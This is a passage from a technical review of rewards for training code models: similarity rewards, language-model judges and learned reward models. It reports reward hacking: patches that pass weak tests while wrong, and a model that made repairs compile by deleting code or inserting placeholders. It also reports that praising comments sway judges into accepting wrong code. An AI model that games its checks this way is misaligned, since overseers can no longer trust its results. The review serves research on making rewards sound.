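|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.3 | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Original Llama 3.3, majority of 20 attempts | 44.6% | 16.6% |
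| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| SWE-RL | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the original model comes from learning the format. The original model got the format right on only about one issue in eight. It fixed 44% of those, compared with 36% for the SWE-RL model, though those issues may have been easier. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is fairer because both models nearly always used the correct format. SWE-RL fixed 26 more of the 500 issues than the fine-tuned model, a difference of 5.2 percentage points.

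The model also improved on some tasks unrelated to patches. On CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict a short program's output or find an input that produces a given output, its scores rose by 11 to 14 points. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, its score rose from 76.2% to 79.9%. On a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, but the gain was smaller, from 70.9% to 73.7%, when the graders ignored how the answer was formatted. Scores on BigCodeBench's hard tasks did not change. None of these programming scores fell, as they should have if the reward had mainly taught the model to write plausible but wrong code.

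### Why an imperfect reward can still teach

Wei and colleagues trained a second version with a stricter reward, which gave 1 for an exact copy of the developers' patch and 0 for any other patch in the correct format. This version learned the format about as well but fixed fewer bugs. Its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training because real patches vary so much that it rarely matched one exactly. When no attempt in a group matches, all the correctly formatted ones get the same reward, so the model learns only the format from that group. The similarity reward still ranks those attempts, so the model can learn from a partly correct one. Both rewards compare patches with the developers' patch, so this experiment shows the value of partial credit but not how similarity compares with tests.

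Partial credit helps if the attempts that resemble the reference are usually better than the others in the group, so whether it helps depends on what the other attempts are. The table shows the advantages recalculated after adding other attempts to the group of two.

| Group | Exact copy (1.00) | Wrong near-copy (0.95) | Right but different (0.47) | Wrong format (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original two | | +1.00 | −1.00 | |
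| With two badly formatted replies | | +1.26 | +0.71 | −0.98 each |
| With an exact copy | +0.81 | +0.60 | −1.41 | |

When half the attempts in a group score very low, the correct program gets a positive advantage, although the incorrect program's is larger. This was probably common early in SWE-RL's training, when Llama rarely produced the correct format. As the low-scoring attempts disappear, the correct program is increasingly compared with near-copies of the reference solution, and its advantage becomes negative.

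However, an exact copy of the reference, which is presumably correct, always scores higher than a near-copy, because only an exact copy scores 1. If a group contains just an exact copy and a near-copy with a wrong operator, the near-copy gets an advantage of −1, however small the difference in score. GRPO can therefore teach the model to get a single operator right if some attempts match the reference exactly.

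A correct program written differently from the reference has no such protection. This suggests that a similarity reward may do more lasting harm by rejecting correct programs than by accepting incorrect ones. Wei and colleagues mention only the rejection of correct programs among their limitations, warning that the reward may keep the model from exploring other solutions that work equally well.

### Asking another model whether two patches match

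Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, tried to give credit to fixes that work but look different. They were training NVIDIA models of 8 and 14 billion parameters and wanted to use more bugs than earlier projects, which had run tests in isolated containers and managed only about 10,000. Their reward has four cases:

- 1 if the patch is identical to the developers' patch
- 0 if it leaves the code unchanged
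- −1 if the program that reads the patch can't parse it
- otherwise, the probability that another model answers "YES" when asked whether the two patches are semantically similar

The other model is Kimi-Dev-72B, which specialises in software. Using its probability and not just its answer gives a graded reward, so patches that get the same answer can still receive different scores.

To see whether this helped, Wang and colleagues trained an early 14-billion-parameter version with each kind of reward. The lexical reward used text similarity instead of the "YES" probability. They also tried setting any similarity or probability below 0.5 to zero. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues fixed, averaged over four runs. In the last column, the model received the four files that a search procedure ranked as most relevant, which might not include the right ones.

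| Reward | Given the right files | Given four retrieved files |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Lexical similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Lexical similarity, zero below 0.5 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Probability of "YES" | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Probability of "YES", zero below 0.5 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

All four rewards helped. The gains were larger with retrieved files, perhaps because some of the training tasks also included irrelevant files and the model learned to ignore them. The differences between the rewards were much smaller than these gains. Even without the cut-off, the "YES" probability beat lexical similarity by only 0.4 points (about two issues) with the right files and 1.1 points (about five or six issues) with retrieved ones.

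The cut-off slightly improved results with the lexical reward but not with the other one. Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical similarity is an unreliable guide below 0.5. This makes sense because a low score can come from a bad patch or from a good one written differently, like the `sum` version of `total`, which scored 0.47. But the cut-off raised the results by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, equivalent to one or two issues, so this is weak evidence for a boundary at 0.5.

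In an earlier stage, the 14-billion-parameter model was trained on programming-contest problems and rewarded only if its program passed every test. This hardly affected its SWE-bench result, which went from 39.7% to 39.6%. The later stage, which used real bugs and the patch reward based on "YES" probabilities, raised it to 43.1%. Because the tasks and the reward both changed, this doesn't show that the patch reward is better than tests. It does suggest that training on the right kind of task with an imperfect reward can be more useful than training on a different kind with a stricter one.

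### Similarity and tests on the same tasks

A fair comparison requires the same tasks for every reward. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard Python problems, using GRPO and one of five rewards:

- format: whether the reply contains any code
- syntax: whether the code parses
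- static checking: the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely mistakes and poor style without running the code
- similarity: resemblance to a reference solution
- execution: the share of tests passed

The similarity reward combines two cosine similarities. One, weighted 30%, compares short token sequences and counts rare ones more heavily. The other, weighted 70%, compares the depth of the two syntax trees and how often each kind of node and parent-child link occurs in them. If the trees record operators and numbers only as broad types, a wrong constant will barely affect this score.

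Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write programs from left to right, like most language models. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over repeated passes. The table shows the share of tasks the models solved on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems.

| Model and test set | Before | Similarity | Static checking | Execution |
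|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.854 | 0.915 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.297 | 0.280 | 0.300 | 0.291 |
| Seed-Coder, HumanEval | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| Seed-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.337 | 0.336 |
| DiffuCoder, HumanEval | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.677 | 0.591 |
| DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | 0.134 | 0.071 | 0.155 | 0.123 |
| Dream-Coder, HumanEval | 0.701 | 0.640 | 0.738 | 0.683 |
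| Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.174 | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.199 |

The study tested four models on five test sets, for 20 combinations. Training on similarity raised the score in 9 of them and lowered it in 10, while training on execution raised it in 12 and lowered it in 7. Seed-Coder gained slightly from similarity overall, mainly on MBPP, where its score rose from 0.852 to 0.868. DiffuCoder had the largest loss on LiveCodeBench, where its score fell by almost half, though it improved on HumanEval.

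Many of these differences are small. Qwen2.5-Coder solved three fewer of HumanEval's 164 tasks after training on similarity and five more after training on execution. Ouyang and colleagues trained each combination only once. Static checking did best overall, raising 15 of the 20 scores, although Pylint doesn't run the program or check it against the task. In training this short, a reward's effect evidently depends on more than how well it identifies correct programs.

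One result does suggest that training on similarity may produce programs that resemble the reference but are wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder this way, its HumanEval score rose to 0.909 with easy problems, reached 0.890 with medium ones and fell to 0.866 with hard ones. They suggest that programs resembling the reference are more likely to be wrong on harder problems. But they did not count such programs, and DiffuCoder showed the opposite pattern on HumanEval, scoring 0.598 after training on easy problems and 0.689 after training on hard ones.

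The contrast with SWE-RL fits the table of advantages. Llama's replies were mostly unusable at first, so almost any reward that favoured sensible edits would have helped. Qwen2.5-Coder already solved 88% of HumanEval, so it had less to gain from a reward that mostly separates sensible programs from hopeless ones. The studies also differ in model size, type of task and similarity formula, so this is only one possible explanation.

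With the similarity reward, the two left-to-right models wrote shorter replies, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to the concise reference solutions. The shorter replies made training faster, whereas running tests roughly doubled these models' training time compared with the rewards that needed the least compute.

### Where researchers still train on similarity

Similarity rewards remain common where tests are scarce, especially in repairing security flaws. According to *Two Views, One Fix* (2026), no published collection of C and C++ flaws on the scale of the widely used Big-Vul includes tests that try to exploit each flaw.

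Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SeCuRepair*, criticise SWE-RL's reward for penalising valid patches that look different. Their own reward is the average of four similarities between the generated repair and the developers' one:

reward = (BLEU + syntax tree + data flow + control flow) / 4

Control flow describes the order in which statements can run. A patch that doesn't parse gets a reward of zero. After initial fine-tuning on worked examples, training a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward raised its CodeBLEU score on Big-Vul from 29.6 to 36.1 out of 100.

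That gain is weak evidence of better security, because CodeBLEU has largely the same components as the reward the model was trained on. Yang and colleagues therefore also asked four experts to rate 309 repairs from 1 to 5 on how close their meaning was to the developers' version. The experts gave 58% of the model's repairs at least a 3, which the researchers count as a workable draft, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Only 31 of the 309 repairs got a 5, and nobody ran the repaired code.

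Other researchers combine similarity with different evidence. *SynthFix* (2026) adds a scanner for known patterns of security flaws and runs public tests where they exist. Masud and colleagues describe PPO-Coder, which similarly adds similarity of syntax trees and data flow to a reward from running the code, so that the model gets some guidance even when every attempt fails. They warn against just adding such scores together, because high similarity can then make up for failed tests. They prefer to count other scores only after a program has passed.

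Some methods have no reference solution. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) trains a model while it is in use, without tests, by rewarding textual similarity to a stand-in target. If the target is wrong, even an exact copy of it is wrong, so this reward lacks the one safeguard of SWE-RL's reward.

### Has anyone seen a model learn to write wrong look-alikes?

The claim that training for similarity produces incorrect programs that resemble the reference is still an inference from the high scores that near-copies receive. Masud and colleagues list the mismatch between similarity and correctness as a recurring failure of reward design, but their examples are systems that use similarity rewards, not models shown to exploit them.

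To test whether this training produces more programs that look right but fail, researchers would have to run the model's attempts throughout training and count those that closely resemble the reference but fail. If their share grew while the average reward rose, the reward would be reinforcing incorrect code. The solve rates in the studies above can't show this. For instance, Qwen2.5-Coder's lower HumanEval score could come from such programs, shorter replies or chance.

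Nepal and colleagues observed something comparable with a different score, whether a repair compiles. They repeatedly showed a model the compiler's error messages and let it revise its repairs. More of the repairs then compiled, but they became less similar to the developers' fixes. In some of the repairs that newly compiled, the model had just deleted code or inserted placeholders. They did not retrain the model, so this shows only that pursuing a poor score can produce worse repairs.

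Tests can also reward wrong programs. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded bug-fixing attempts used to train the model SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the correct fix on a case described in the bug report. In a second collection, Open-SWE-Traces, 2.3% of the sampled successful attempts were wrong. The SWE-RL and Nemotron-Cascade results don't include a comparable count, so we can't yet say which kind of reward trains models on more wrong programs.

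## Do language-model judges mistake resemblance for correctness?

A language-model judge reads a program as text, but unlike a similarity formula, it can also work out what the program would do. Even so, in published tests, judges from 2024 and 2025 relied partly on appearance. They tended to call two programs equivalent when the code looked alike, and adding a comment or renaming variables could change their verdicts. Some models accepted more than a third of the wrong programs, while others rejected half of the right ones.

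A model can have one of these three abilities without the others: telling whether two programs are equivalent, giving the same verdict when only a program's appearance changes, and noticing a small bug.

### Telling whether two programs are equivalent

*EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on whether pairs of programs always behave the same way. Its 2,400 pairs fall into six categories, and half the pairs in each category are equivalent, so guessing scores 50%. The table describes four of the categories and gives the models' average accuracy and the best model's accuracy.

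| Category | Equivalent pairs | Other pairs | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C programs | one copy lacks code that had no effect | one copy lacks code that had an effect | 49.0% | 76.2% |
| CUDA programs, which run on graphics chips | one calculation, organised in two ways | code from different programs | 53.4% | 63.8% |
| Assembly code | a rewrite that a tool has proved equivalent | a rewrite that failed a test | 66.7% | 84.5% |
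| Python contest solutions | two accepted solutions | an accepted solution and a wrong one | 68.6% | 89.0% |

The other two categories involve renamed variables. When renaming was the only change, the average was 78.1%, the highest of any category. When the programs also used different algorithms, it was 68.5%, almost the same as for different algorithms without renaming.

The C programs are the closest to wrong look-alikes. They average 541 lines, and in every pair one program is a copy of the other with something removed. Resemblance therefore can't distinguish the equivalent pairs from the rest, and a model that relied on it would score about 50%. Most of the models scored about that or less, seven of them below 45%. Only o3-mini (68.8%) and o4-mini (76.2%), which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored above 56%.

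The CUDA programs test the opposite case, in which equivalent programs look different. GPT-4o recognised none of the 200 equivalent pairs, and o3-mini recognised only 27.5%. Both were right on at least 90% of the non-equivalent pairs, but those pairs came from different programs, so a model could get them right by answering "no" whenever two programs looked different. The result is therefore little evidence that either model would catch an incorrect program that looks like a correct one.

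To measure the effect of appearance more directly, Li, Wei and colleagues scored each pair's resemblance with Moss, a plagiarism detector. As resemblance rose, the models became more accurate on equivalent pairs and less accurate on non-equivalent pairs. Both trends were statistically significant. We would expect this if the models treated resemblance as evidence of equivalence, though they may also have used other evidence.

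In one test, o3-mini correctly judged that two CUDA programs for multiplying a matrix by a vector were equivalent. In the faster program, many threads copy part of the vector into shared memory and then read it. One command makes every thread wait until the copying is finished, and another makes them wait until all have finished reading before anything is overwritten. The researchers deleted each command in turn, so that some threads could read the wrong values, but o3-mini still judged the programs equivalent both times. It recognised both errors and explained them correctly only after a hint that synchronisation commands were missing.

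In *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2025) edited Python programs in more than 20 ways, some of which changed what the code did. The language models they tested were barely better than traditional text-matching scores at telling which programs were still equivalent to the originals. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues found that simple edits made models significantly worse at this task.

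The newest model in the EquiBench results dates from April 2025, so the scores may not describe later models. Accuracy across all pairs rose quickly, from 65.0% for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 82.3% for o4-mini five months later. o4-mini's extra reasoning probably accounts for much of that gain, but prompting GPT-4o to think step by step did not produce a similar one. Its accuracy fell to 62.5%.

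### Changing the appearance and keeping the behaviour

Moon, Hwang and colleagues tested whether judges give the same verdict when a program looks different but does the same thing (*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, 2025). For each of five languages, they took 200 problems from beginners' programming contests, with one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. The judges saw the problem and one program, without a reference solution, and reasoned step by step before answering.

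The researchers then changed each program in six ways that don't affect what it does. Four added comments that praised the code, mentioned the author's experience or described the wrong task. The other two gave the variables meaningless names or added functions the program never uses. The table shows the results for Python. Each cell gives the share of incorrect programs accepted, followed by the share of correct programs rejected.

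| Judge | Original code | Comment calls the code correct | Variables renamed | Comment describes another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% / 15% | 49% / 8% | 45% / 13% | 18% / 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% / 20% | 48% / 12% | 48% / 16% | 24% / 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% / 36% | 35% / 17% | 31% / 27% | 15% / 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% / 51% | 42% / 17% | 18% / 50% | 7% / 76% |

These changes mostly made the judges more lenient or more strict, and had less effect on how well they told right programs from wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy over both kinds of program was 74% on the original code and 71% to 72% after each of the three changes. Total accuracy therefore hides most of the effect. A comment can raise false acceptances from 37% to 49%, which matters a great deal if a grader has to reject wrong programs.

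The judges were asked whether the program was correct, and a comment that describes the wrong task doesn't affect that. Such a comment might still reasonably make a human reviewer suspicious.

Renaming variables lowers a program's similarity score by making it look less like the reference, as happened with `total`. But it made the language-model judges more likely to accept a program in 80% of the cases that Moon and colleagues examined, even though the new names were random letters. Moon and colleagues suggest that the judges treated long names as a sign of sophistication. Whatever the reason, resemblance to ordinary code doesn't fully explain the judges' decisions.

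Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but adding more made the judge more lenient. With eight unused functions added, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the wrong Python programs. The researchers also had this model write test cases before giving its verdict. Changes in appearance then affected its verdicts less, particularly on wrong programs, but its accuracy on unmodified code fell from 72% to 67%.

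A judge that changes its verdict because of a comment may still reject wrong look-alikes. This experiment changes a program's appearance but not its behaviour, whereas a wrong look-alike behaves differently while appearing nearly the same. A grader can ignore changes in appearance and still accept wrong look-alikes. Using placeholders, for example, stopped renaming from affecting the similarity score, but it also gave a perfect score to the version of `total` that started from 1.

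### Notes about the code

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) kept the code the same and changed only how the prompt described it. Their judges compared a right and a wrong answer to the same task, from a collection of 5,352 such pairs. The researchers attached a short note to the first answer, for instance about its tone or length, and repeated the test with the answers in the opposite order.

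The clearest results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small code model. The table shows how often it chose the first program in the code-writing tasks.

| Note about the first program | Chose it when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 56% |
| Its author sounds confident | 93% | 92% |
| It is long and detailed | 30% | 28% |

With the note about confidence, the model chose the first program more than nine times out of ten, whether or not it worked. If the researchers had always put the working program first, the note would have seemed to raise accuracy from 61% to 93%. But even without a note, the model could hardly tell the working program from the broken one, so it had little reason to reject the suggestion. Stronger judges might resist it better.

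The paper also reports results for an unspecified GPT model, but they seem to contain an error. The researchers tested 11 notes on three kinds of task. In all 33 combinations, the published change in the GPT model's accuracy matches the change for Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, to two decimal places. Two models tested separately would not agree so exactly. Until someone explains or corrects these figures, they can't be used as evidence about larger judges.

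The results for Qwen3-4B need some caution too, because it gave a verdict in the required form for only about 44% of the pairs.

### Accepting wrong programs

The most direct way to test a judge is to give it right and wrong programs and count its errors. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, using eight models as judges and 2,686 Java and Python functions, some written by people and the rest by the same eight models. For each verdict, the judge saw the task description and one function, and the researchers compared the verdict with the results of the task's tests.

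They first had to check the tests. They dropped 59 tasks because the reference solution failed its own tests. They also dropped 9 Java tasks in which an empty function passed, and 18 more tasks in which a function passed by only returning a fixed value such as 0. This left 374 of the original 460 tasks.

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall, but it accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and 35% of the wrong Python ones. It also rejected 28% of the right Java functions and 54% of the right Python ones. The researchers summarised its agreement with the tests as Cohen's kappa:

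*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of programs on which the judge and the tests agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python, and smaller models did worse. The smallest, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, barely distinguished right from wrong Java functions, accepting 82% of the right ones and 79% of the wrong ones.

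These errors may have causes other than resemblance. The wrong functions were whatever the models happened to write, so some may have looked nothing like a correct solution, and the same is true of the contest solutions that Moon and colleagues used. A judge could have accepted a wrong program because it misunderstood the task or traced the code incorrectly.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used programs that are much closer to wrong look-alikes. For each of more than 700 Python tasks, they paired a correct solution with a buggy one. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a collection of classic algorithms with known defects. Typical bugs included a wrong operator, a wrong value and missing logic. For MBPP, they built many of the buggy programs by joining a faulty opening to the rest of the correct solution, so the two versions share much of their code.

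Jin and Chen gave these programs to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared three prompts. The first asked only whether the code met the requirement, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third added a request for a corrected program. The models often rejected correct code, and the more detailed prompts produced more misjudgements. The models also accepted buggy programs, but Jin and Chen treat the excessive strictness as the main finding.

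Asking for an explanation made the judges worse, although reasoning usually helps. These prompts ask for the verdict first, so the explanation can only justify a decision the model has already made. The result is therefore not evidence against letting a judge reason before it answers. The longest prompt also asks for an explanation and a correction only if the answer is "no", which may suggest to the model that it is expected to find a fault.

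### Do judges err more by rejecting correct programs?

Studies do not consistently find the strictness that Jin and Chen reported. The table compares the two kinds of error for judges that were given one program at a time.

| Judge | Programs | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | Java functions, Crupi and colleagues | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Python functions, Crupi and colleagues | 35% | 54% |
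| GPT-4o | Python contest solutions, Moon and colleagues | 37% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Python contest solutions, Moon and colleagues | 19% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Python contest solutions, Moon and colleagues | 17% | 51% |

GPT-4-turbo was too lenient with Java and too strict with Python. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet erred in opposite directions on the same contest solutions, and did so again in C++, Java and JavaScript. The balance between the two errors evidently depends on the model, the programs and the prompt, so it is premature to say that judges in general are too strict.

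Some of the rejections may also have been right. Most studies count a program as correct if it passes its tests, so a judge that rejects a program for a real bug the tests miss is scored as wrong. Partly for this reason, Crupi and colleagues removed the weakest test suites, those that an empty function could pass. But the remaining suites may still miss an error in one special case.

Which error does more harm depends on how many of the programs are wrong. Suppose a judge has GPT-4-turbo's error rates for Java and grades 100 programs, half of them correct. It accepts 36 correct programs and 25 wrong ones, so 41% of the programs it accepts are wrong. If only 10 of the 100 are correct, it accepts about 7 correct programs and 45 wrong ones, so 86% of the programs it accepts are wrong.

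Llama 3.1 70B, a stricter judge, accepted 17% of the wrong Python programs and rejected 51% of the right ones. At those error rates, if half the programs are right, about a quarter of those it accepts are wrong. If only one in ten is right, about three quarters of those it accepts are wrong. Even a strict judge can therefore accept mostly wrong programs when a task is so hard that few programs are right.

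### Judges that see a reference solution

The judges in the last two groups of studies worked from a description of the task. Adding a reference solution should help, because it settles details that the description leaves vague. But it also makes the job more like clone detection, since the judge can compare the two programs without working out what either does. The "YES" probability used as a reward in Nemotron-Cascade comes from a setup close to this one. A trained clone detector that scores two fragments receives much the same information.

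In EquiBench's contest category, models saw the problem, an accepted solution and a second program that was either accepted or wrong. GPT-4o judged 71.0% of these pairs correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71.2%. When Moon and colleagues gave the two models single Python programs, their accuracy was 74% and 72%. These results show no sign of a large benefit from a reference solution, but the comparison is loose because the problems and prompts differed and the models in EquiBench weren't told which program was the accepted one. Moon and colleagues list as an open question whether a reference makes a judge more or less sensitive to comments and variable names.

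A judge can also create its own reference. Zhao and colleagues prompted the judge to solve the task itself and then compare both programs with its answer. A judge whose solution is wrong may prefer a program that makes the same mistake. Even with a correct solution, it has to recognise when a program that uses a different method does the same thing. The models tested in EquiBench had the most difficulty with this on the CUDA code.

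A judge can instead trace the code on a particular input, which does not rely on resemblance. A test suite does the same check by running the program. Given the list [2, 3], the version of `total` that starts from 1 returns 6, and the version that calls `sum` returns 5. A judge that traces the steps correctly will reject the first and has no reason to reject the second, even though the first scored 0.95 for similarity and the second 0.47.

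A judge that works through a few sample inputs has the same limitation as a test suite. One incorrect output proves a program wrong, but correct outputs on a few inputs don't rule out errors on others. One of Kapoor and Khan's mutants of the power-of-two program fails only when the input is 2, so a judge that works through 5 and 10 correctly will still accept it.

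## Do trained reward models share the weakness of trained clone detectors?

A code reward model usually learns from the results of running code, so its training encourages it to learn what makes a program work more than a clone detector's training does. Most of the reward models in a 2026 benchmark rejected hand-made bugs in well-known programs, which code embeddings mostly fail to do. But on a small set of wrong programs that were nearly correct, two thirds of the same models scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing.

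### Training a reward model on test results

Reward models for code are usually trained much like CodeScore. A language model writes several programs for each task, the programs are run on tests, and a second model learns to predict the test results from the text of the programs.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, used this method to train a model that fixes bugs in real projects. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on fixes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, keeping only those that passed every test. The fine-tuned model then wrote four patches for each bug. The researchers ran each patch and turned the outcome into a target score:

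target = *w*₁ × (1 if the patch can be applied, otherwise 0) + *w*₂ × (share of tests passed) − penalty for large edits

They trained two reward models on the outcomes, each based on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The sequence-level model gives the whole patch one score. Its training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = *λ* × (score − target)² − *w* × log *σ*(score of better patch − score of worse patch)

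Here *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the better patch scores 2 and the worse one 1, *σ*(1) is 0.73 and the second part adds 0.31*w* to the loss, where *w* is its weight. If the scores are swapped, it adds 1.31*w*. The second part therefore trains the model to put patches in the right order, and the first keeps its scores close to the targets.

The line-level model estimates which edits in a patch matter by splitting the patch into blocks of consecutive added or deleted lines and scoring each block. In training, every block in a passing patch counts as good. For failing patches, the researchers used the stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the test failed, to look for the blocks at fault. They could trace the failure directly for 62% of their failing examples and used rougher rules for the rest. In a manual check, 41 of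 50 direct labels looked right, but only 32 of 50 labels that marked a whole function as faulty did.

During reinforcement learning, the line-level model divides the patch's overall score among the blocks:

share of a block = e^(*s*/0.5) / (sum of e^(*s*/0.5) over all blocks)

where *s* is the block's score. Two blocks that score 1 and 0 get 88% and 12%. The shares always add up to 1, so the line-level model can't rescue a patch that the sequence-level model scores badly, or sink one that it scores well. If a wrong patch gets a high reward, the fault lies with the sequence-level model.

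Li, Wang and colleagues also trained a version with a fixed similarity reward, the BLEU score between each patch and the developers' patch. The table gives the share of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, which is in Python, and on Defects4J, a set of 835 Java bugs. The training data contained no Java.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Defects4J |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 23.4% | 14.9% |
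| With BLEU as the reward | 35.6% | 13.8% |
| With the sequence-level model | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| With both reward models | 40.7% | 24.8% |

On Python bugs, training with BLEU produced a gain of 12 points, compared with 15 for the sequence-level model. On Java bugs, BLEU made the repair model slightly worse, while the learned reward still helped. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute BLEU's poorer results to correct fixes that look different from the developers' patches. For 41% of the bugs their system fixed, its patch and the developers' had less than half of their tokens in common, measured by Jaccard similarity. The results are direct evidence that a reward model can be a better training signal than similarity, but the experiment didn't test whether the reward model accepts wrong fixes that look like correct ones.

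### Five differences from clone detection

Reward models and clone detectors are often built from similar neural networks, but they differ in their inputs, their training data and how their scores are used.

| | Trained clone detector | Code reward model | Effect on the weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | two programs | a task and one program | less likely |
| Question | whether the programs are alike | whether the program does the task | less likely |
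| Labels | often a shared topic, as in BigCloneBench | usually test results | less likely |
| Negative examples | mostly programs for other tasks | failed attempts at the same task | less likely |
| Use | scores existing code | scores a model in training to raise that score | more likely |

The last column is reasoning from the design, not measurement, and each entry needs some qualification.

A reward model isn't given a reference solution, so it can't give the broken `gcd` a high score just for resembling the correct one. It also scores each program separately, so it can rank the correct one higher. A similarity score can't show which of the two is broken, because similarity is symmetric.

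A trained reward model can still learn what correct programs usually look like. The sequence-level model in *BOOSTAPR* receives only the patch, not the bug report, so it can't compare the two. Yet on new examples it ranked the better of two patches first 82.4% of the time. Some of these comparisons were probably easy, since the target score also depends on whether the patch can be applied and how large it is, and the text of a patch gives clues to both. But the model also scored a randomly chosen successful patch above a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time.

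Li, Wang and colleagues deliberately left the bug report out of the reward model's input because including it lowered the final result from 40.7% to 39.4%, a difference of only about six of the 500 issues. They suspect that when the report was included, the model learned to recognise easy bugs instead of good patches. Without the report, though, the model can't detect when a patch does the wrong job well. A tidy patch that returned the value from `getSoLinger` would get the same score whether the requested value was that one or the connection's timeout.

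### Labels and near misses

Labels from tests remove the shortcut that misled clone detectors. When every program in a training group attempts the same task and some fail, a model can't tell which ones work just by recognising the task.

However, a wrong program that passes weak tests is labeled correct in the training data, and the reward model learns to accept programs like it. Not all reward models learn from tests, either. *BigCodeReward*, a benchmark described in *BigCodeArena* (2025), uses about 4,700 votes in which people compared programs, and these can reflect taste as well as correctness. Most reward models agreed with the votes more often when they also received the output from running the code, which suggests that the text alone did not give them enough evidence.

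Failed attempts also tend to resemble successful ones even when nobody designs them to. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) had language models write solutions to 4,903 contest problems. They formed groups of two to five programs that the same model wrote for the same problem, with exactly one program in each group passing every test. The average cosine similarity within a group was 0.90 in their training set, where the wrong programs passed fewer than half the tests, and 0.93 in a harder set, where the wrong programs passed 70% to 90%.

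These figures overstate how close the programs are because they come from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Kapoor and Khan's results showed that this model gives high similarity scores to almost any programs for the same task. Developers also affect whether a reward model learns from near misses by choosing which failures to keep. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained models only on the easier groups to see whether they could handle harder ones.

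Other developers deliberately add near misses to their training data. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained a family of reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of better and worse code. In about 55,000 pairs, a language model had inserted bugs into a good answer, with instructions to preserve its "surface-level structure". In about 2,900 others, the worse program passed most but not all of its tests. The largest group consisted of GitHub files before and after a programmer improved them.

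### Small bugs and nearly correct programs

Paul and colleagues also built a benchmark, on which they tested 45 existing reward models and their own. A model gets a pair right if it gives the better program the higher score, so guessing would score 50%. Four of the sets test correctness on closely related programs:

- *Hand-made bugs*: 628 pairs of a HumanEval solution and a copy into which someone inserted a bug
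- *Contest repairs*: 2,430 pairs of a faulty contest program and its repaired version
- *GitHub fixes*: more than 800 files before and after a bug fix
- *Nearly correct*: 37 pairs in which the wrong program passes most of its tests

| Reward model | Hand-made bugs | Contest repairs | GitHub fixes | Nearly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 98.9% | 85.0% | 79.9% | 56.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 98.9% | 84.9% | 77.5% | 37.8% |
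| CodeScaler-8B | 99.0% | 85.6% | 75.9% | 43.2% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 96.2% | 80.7% | 65.1% | 59.5% |
| UltraRM-13B | 88.9% | 67.9% | 73.1% | 16.2% |
| Themis-RM-8B | 98.6% | 89.5% | 89.3% | 62.2% |
| Themis-RM-32B | 99.8% | 92.0% | 93.2% | 89.2% |

The hand-made bugs are the closest match to Kapoor and Khan's mutants, for which embeddings gave the correct program the higher score in only about 56% of comparisons. Of the 45 existing reward models, 29 scored above 95%, so most don't share the weakness on these programs. But HumanEval has been public since 2021, and many of the models may have seen its correct solutions in training. A model that recognises the original text can reject an altered copy without analysing what either program does.

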